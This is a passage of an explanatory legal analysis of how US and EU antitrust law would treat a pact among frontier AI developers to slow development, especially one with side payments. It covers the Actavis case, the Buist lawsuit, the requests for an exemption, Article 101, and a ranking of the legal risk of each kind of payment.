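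A plaintiff could also use the size of the payment as evidence against the pact, arguing that L would not need $1.7 billion to delay its next model if it really believed the model was dangerous. The members could reasonably answer that most of the danger falls on other people, so a company can believe in it and still lose money by acting alone. But they would then have to admit that the payment replaces profits from competition. They would also need the judge to accept a lower risk of disaster as a justification for the payment, which the engineers' case makes doubtful.

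The Court also pointed out in *Actavis* that drug companies can settle without a payment, by agreeing that the generic may enter before the patent expires. A judge might likewise ask why the developers did not adopt a common testing standard without payments. The developers would need evidence that the pact would fail without the money.

Payments in kind raise the same problem under competition law. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied *Actavis* to a drug company that had paid no cash but had promised not to launch its own generic version in competition with its rival's. Computing power or shares could also count as payment.

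### What legal risk does to stability

The risk of a lawsuit makes a pact harder to hold together even if nobody ever sues. In the original example, the pact of all three developers has a surplus of 8. Suppose its members see a 10% chance of losing a case that would cost them a combined 100, and that a developer can avoid this risk by leaving at the start. The expected loss of 10 lowers the pact's worth from 120 to 110, while the outside options still add up to 112, so the pact can no longer pay all three developers enough to stay.

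A secret payment is even riskier, because the Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel that reports it. That member may also owe its customers only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Enforcers want cartels to collapse, so these rules give members a reason to leave, but they matter much less for a pact that publishes its terms.

Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. If M stopped paying after L had held back, L might be unable to collect the money it was owed.

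### The requests for an exemption

Developers were asking for clearer rules well before September 2026. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to say what safety coordination existing law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Early in August 2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring companies from working together on AI security risks. Senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

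In his call for pacing on 12 September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but his response was the first public sign of how the administration viewed the idea, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

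On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They seek triple damages and an injunction, and want to represent other customers too. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

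*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on press reports and the executives' own statements. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their coordination was legally risky, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

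The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints like this one to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. An executive who endorses an essay hasn't obviously promised anything, and all the companies stayed free to release new models. A side payment would remove this defence, because a contract in which one developer pays another to slow down is direct evidence of an agreement.

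By October, the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would go well beyond Amodei's waiver for talks. The Trump administration dismissed the request that month as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

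None of these requests is known to have covered payments. A waiver for safety talks would let L, M and F discuss a slowdown but not pay each other for one. Even an exemption for a coordinated slowdown might not be enough, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Developers that want to use side payments would need Congress to name the payments explicitly in the exemption. Asking for permission to pay competitors to hold back would probably confirm Ferguson's suspicions.

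By early December, there was no reported ruling in *Buist* and no sign that Congress had passed an exemption. Amodei's essay of 30 November lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. An antitrust waiver is not among them. If a law set the speed limit, each developer could slow down by obeying it and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

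### Exemption, guidance or neither

Lawyers disagree about how much existing law restricts joint safety work. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for it than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. One precedent is the federal government's use of the Defense Production Act during the pandemic, which let medical suppliers coordinate and gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

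Felstead thinks legal uncertainty does harm even where the law would permit cooperation, because a company that fears an investigation may not cooperate at all. Until 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The forms of cooperation discussed include shared safety tests, pooled computing power for safety work, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead considers limits on output one of the main antitrust concerns, and a pause is the most likely of these measures to raise it.

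In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that no exemption is necessary but guidance would help. Several suggested the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies, before they carry out a plan, whether it would challenge it. One expert preferred regulation to any agreement among developers, and another thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under current law.

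The experts also disagreed about what a court may consider. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would require enforcers to weigh safety against competition, which they are not trained to do and which the engineers' case may forbid. At least one would accept an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one could become a slippery slope.

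Distrust of the industry is common even among people who support some cooperation. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Even Hanley and Rao, who dismiss the exemption request as a ruse, suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Incumbents can gain from a slowdown because it gives them more time to sell their existing models. But this is a better argument against a pact that also keeps newcomers out than against restraint itself, because newcomers outside an ordinary pact have a chance to catch up.

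Congress has sometimes overruled the courts on questions like this. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that set their prices jointly and pooled their profits. The next year, Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which exempted some such arrangements to keep struggling newspapers in business. Congress could therefore exempt side payments too, although the newspapers had far more political support than the AI companies have had so far.

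### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where most of them also have customers. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and specifically names those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. The Commission did not fine Daimler because it had reported the agreement.

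The EU also punishes payments for delay. In 2013 the Commission fined the drug maker Lundbeck €93.8 million for paying rivals to hold back generic versions of an antidepressant, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2021.

Article 101(3) allows an otherwise illegal agreement that meets four conditions. A paid safety pact could meet some of them more easily than others:

| Condition | How a paid safety pact might fare |
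|---|---|
| It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress | The members would have to show that slower development makes AI better or safer |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Customers share in the lower risk of disaster, but may wait longer for better models |
| The restriction is indispensable | The members would have to show that the pact would fail without the payment |
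| It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market | This is hardest to meet if every frontier developer joins |

Coalition theory could help with the third condition. If the members could show that L's outside option is 56 and that L would get only 50 by staying without a payment, they would have evidence that the payment is necessary. They would also have to show that the payment is no larger than necessary, so a scheme that gives L a generous share of the surplus would be harder to defend than one that gives L just enough to stay. The fourth condition is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the pact that includes all the developers is often the most valuable one.

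Companies used to be able to ask the Commission for an individual exemption. In 1999 it approved an agreement among the makers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. This is an encouraging precedent for a safety pact, but the manufacturers didn't pay each other, and they could measure how much electricity a washing machine used.

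The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions for exemption, and prove it if someone challenges them. Constantin notes that the only informal safe harbour the Commission has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, and that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance to hold AI safety talks. The Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on new questions, but national courts don't have to follow such letters.

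### Which payments carry the most legal risk

No court or regulator has ranked the payments that developers could use in a safety pact. The ranking below is an inference from the American cases and statutes, and the details of a contract could easily change it.

| Legal risk | Payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Cash for restraint | It pays a rival not to compete |
| 2 | Profit pooling | It weakens the motive to compete |
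| 3 | Equity in a rival | Its legality depends on its likely effect on competition |
| 4 | Compute access | Ordinary supply is lawful, but a condition to slow down may not be |
| 5 | A joint safety fund | Joint research is usually lawful if members stay free to compete |
| 6 (lowest) | Payment by a government | The developers need no agreement with each other |

Profit pooling carries nearly as much antitrust risk as cash payments. In the Tucson newspaper case, the Supreme Court objected that pooling profits in a fixed ratio reduces the incentive to compete, and a 25% profit share in a safety pact would be intended to do exactly that. The risk is slightly lower than for cash only because companies also share profits in lawful joint ventures.

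Equity falls under a different statute, the Clayton Act, which bans buying shares if doing so may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in its customer General Motors. The Act exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment, and Google and Amazon can at least argue that this covers their stakes in Anthropic. Two developers could not make that argument if they swapped a quarter of their shares so that neither would race.

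The legal risk of compute access depends almost entirely on the contract terms. SpaceX can lease chips to Anthropic like any other supplier. If it gave Anthropic a discount for limiting its training on all chips, including those from other suppliers, a court could view the discount as a rival's payment for restraint, and the lease would belong near the top of the table. A condition that Anthropic pass a safety test run by a third party would be easier to defend.

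Felstead describes an existing joint safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The fund pays for independent research into the risks of frontier models. A 1984 law, since extended, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Under it, companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a joint research agreement owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case. But the law doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research, except to guard confidential information, so it wouldn't protect a fund that paid members to slow their own work.

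A windfall clause could belong at either end of the table, depending on its terms. A developer that promises on its own to give money to the public has made no agreement with a competitor. But if the money went only to rivals that had held back, the clause would be a delayed cash payment for restraint.

A government can avoid most of these problems by making a separate contract with each developer. The developers should not negotiate with each other how much each will slow down, because that could be an illegal agreement even if the government pays. In the EU, a member state's payment to a company must also comply with state aid rules. The state usually needs the Commission's approval first, and this is one of the few kinds of payment that the Commission still clears in advance.
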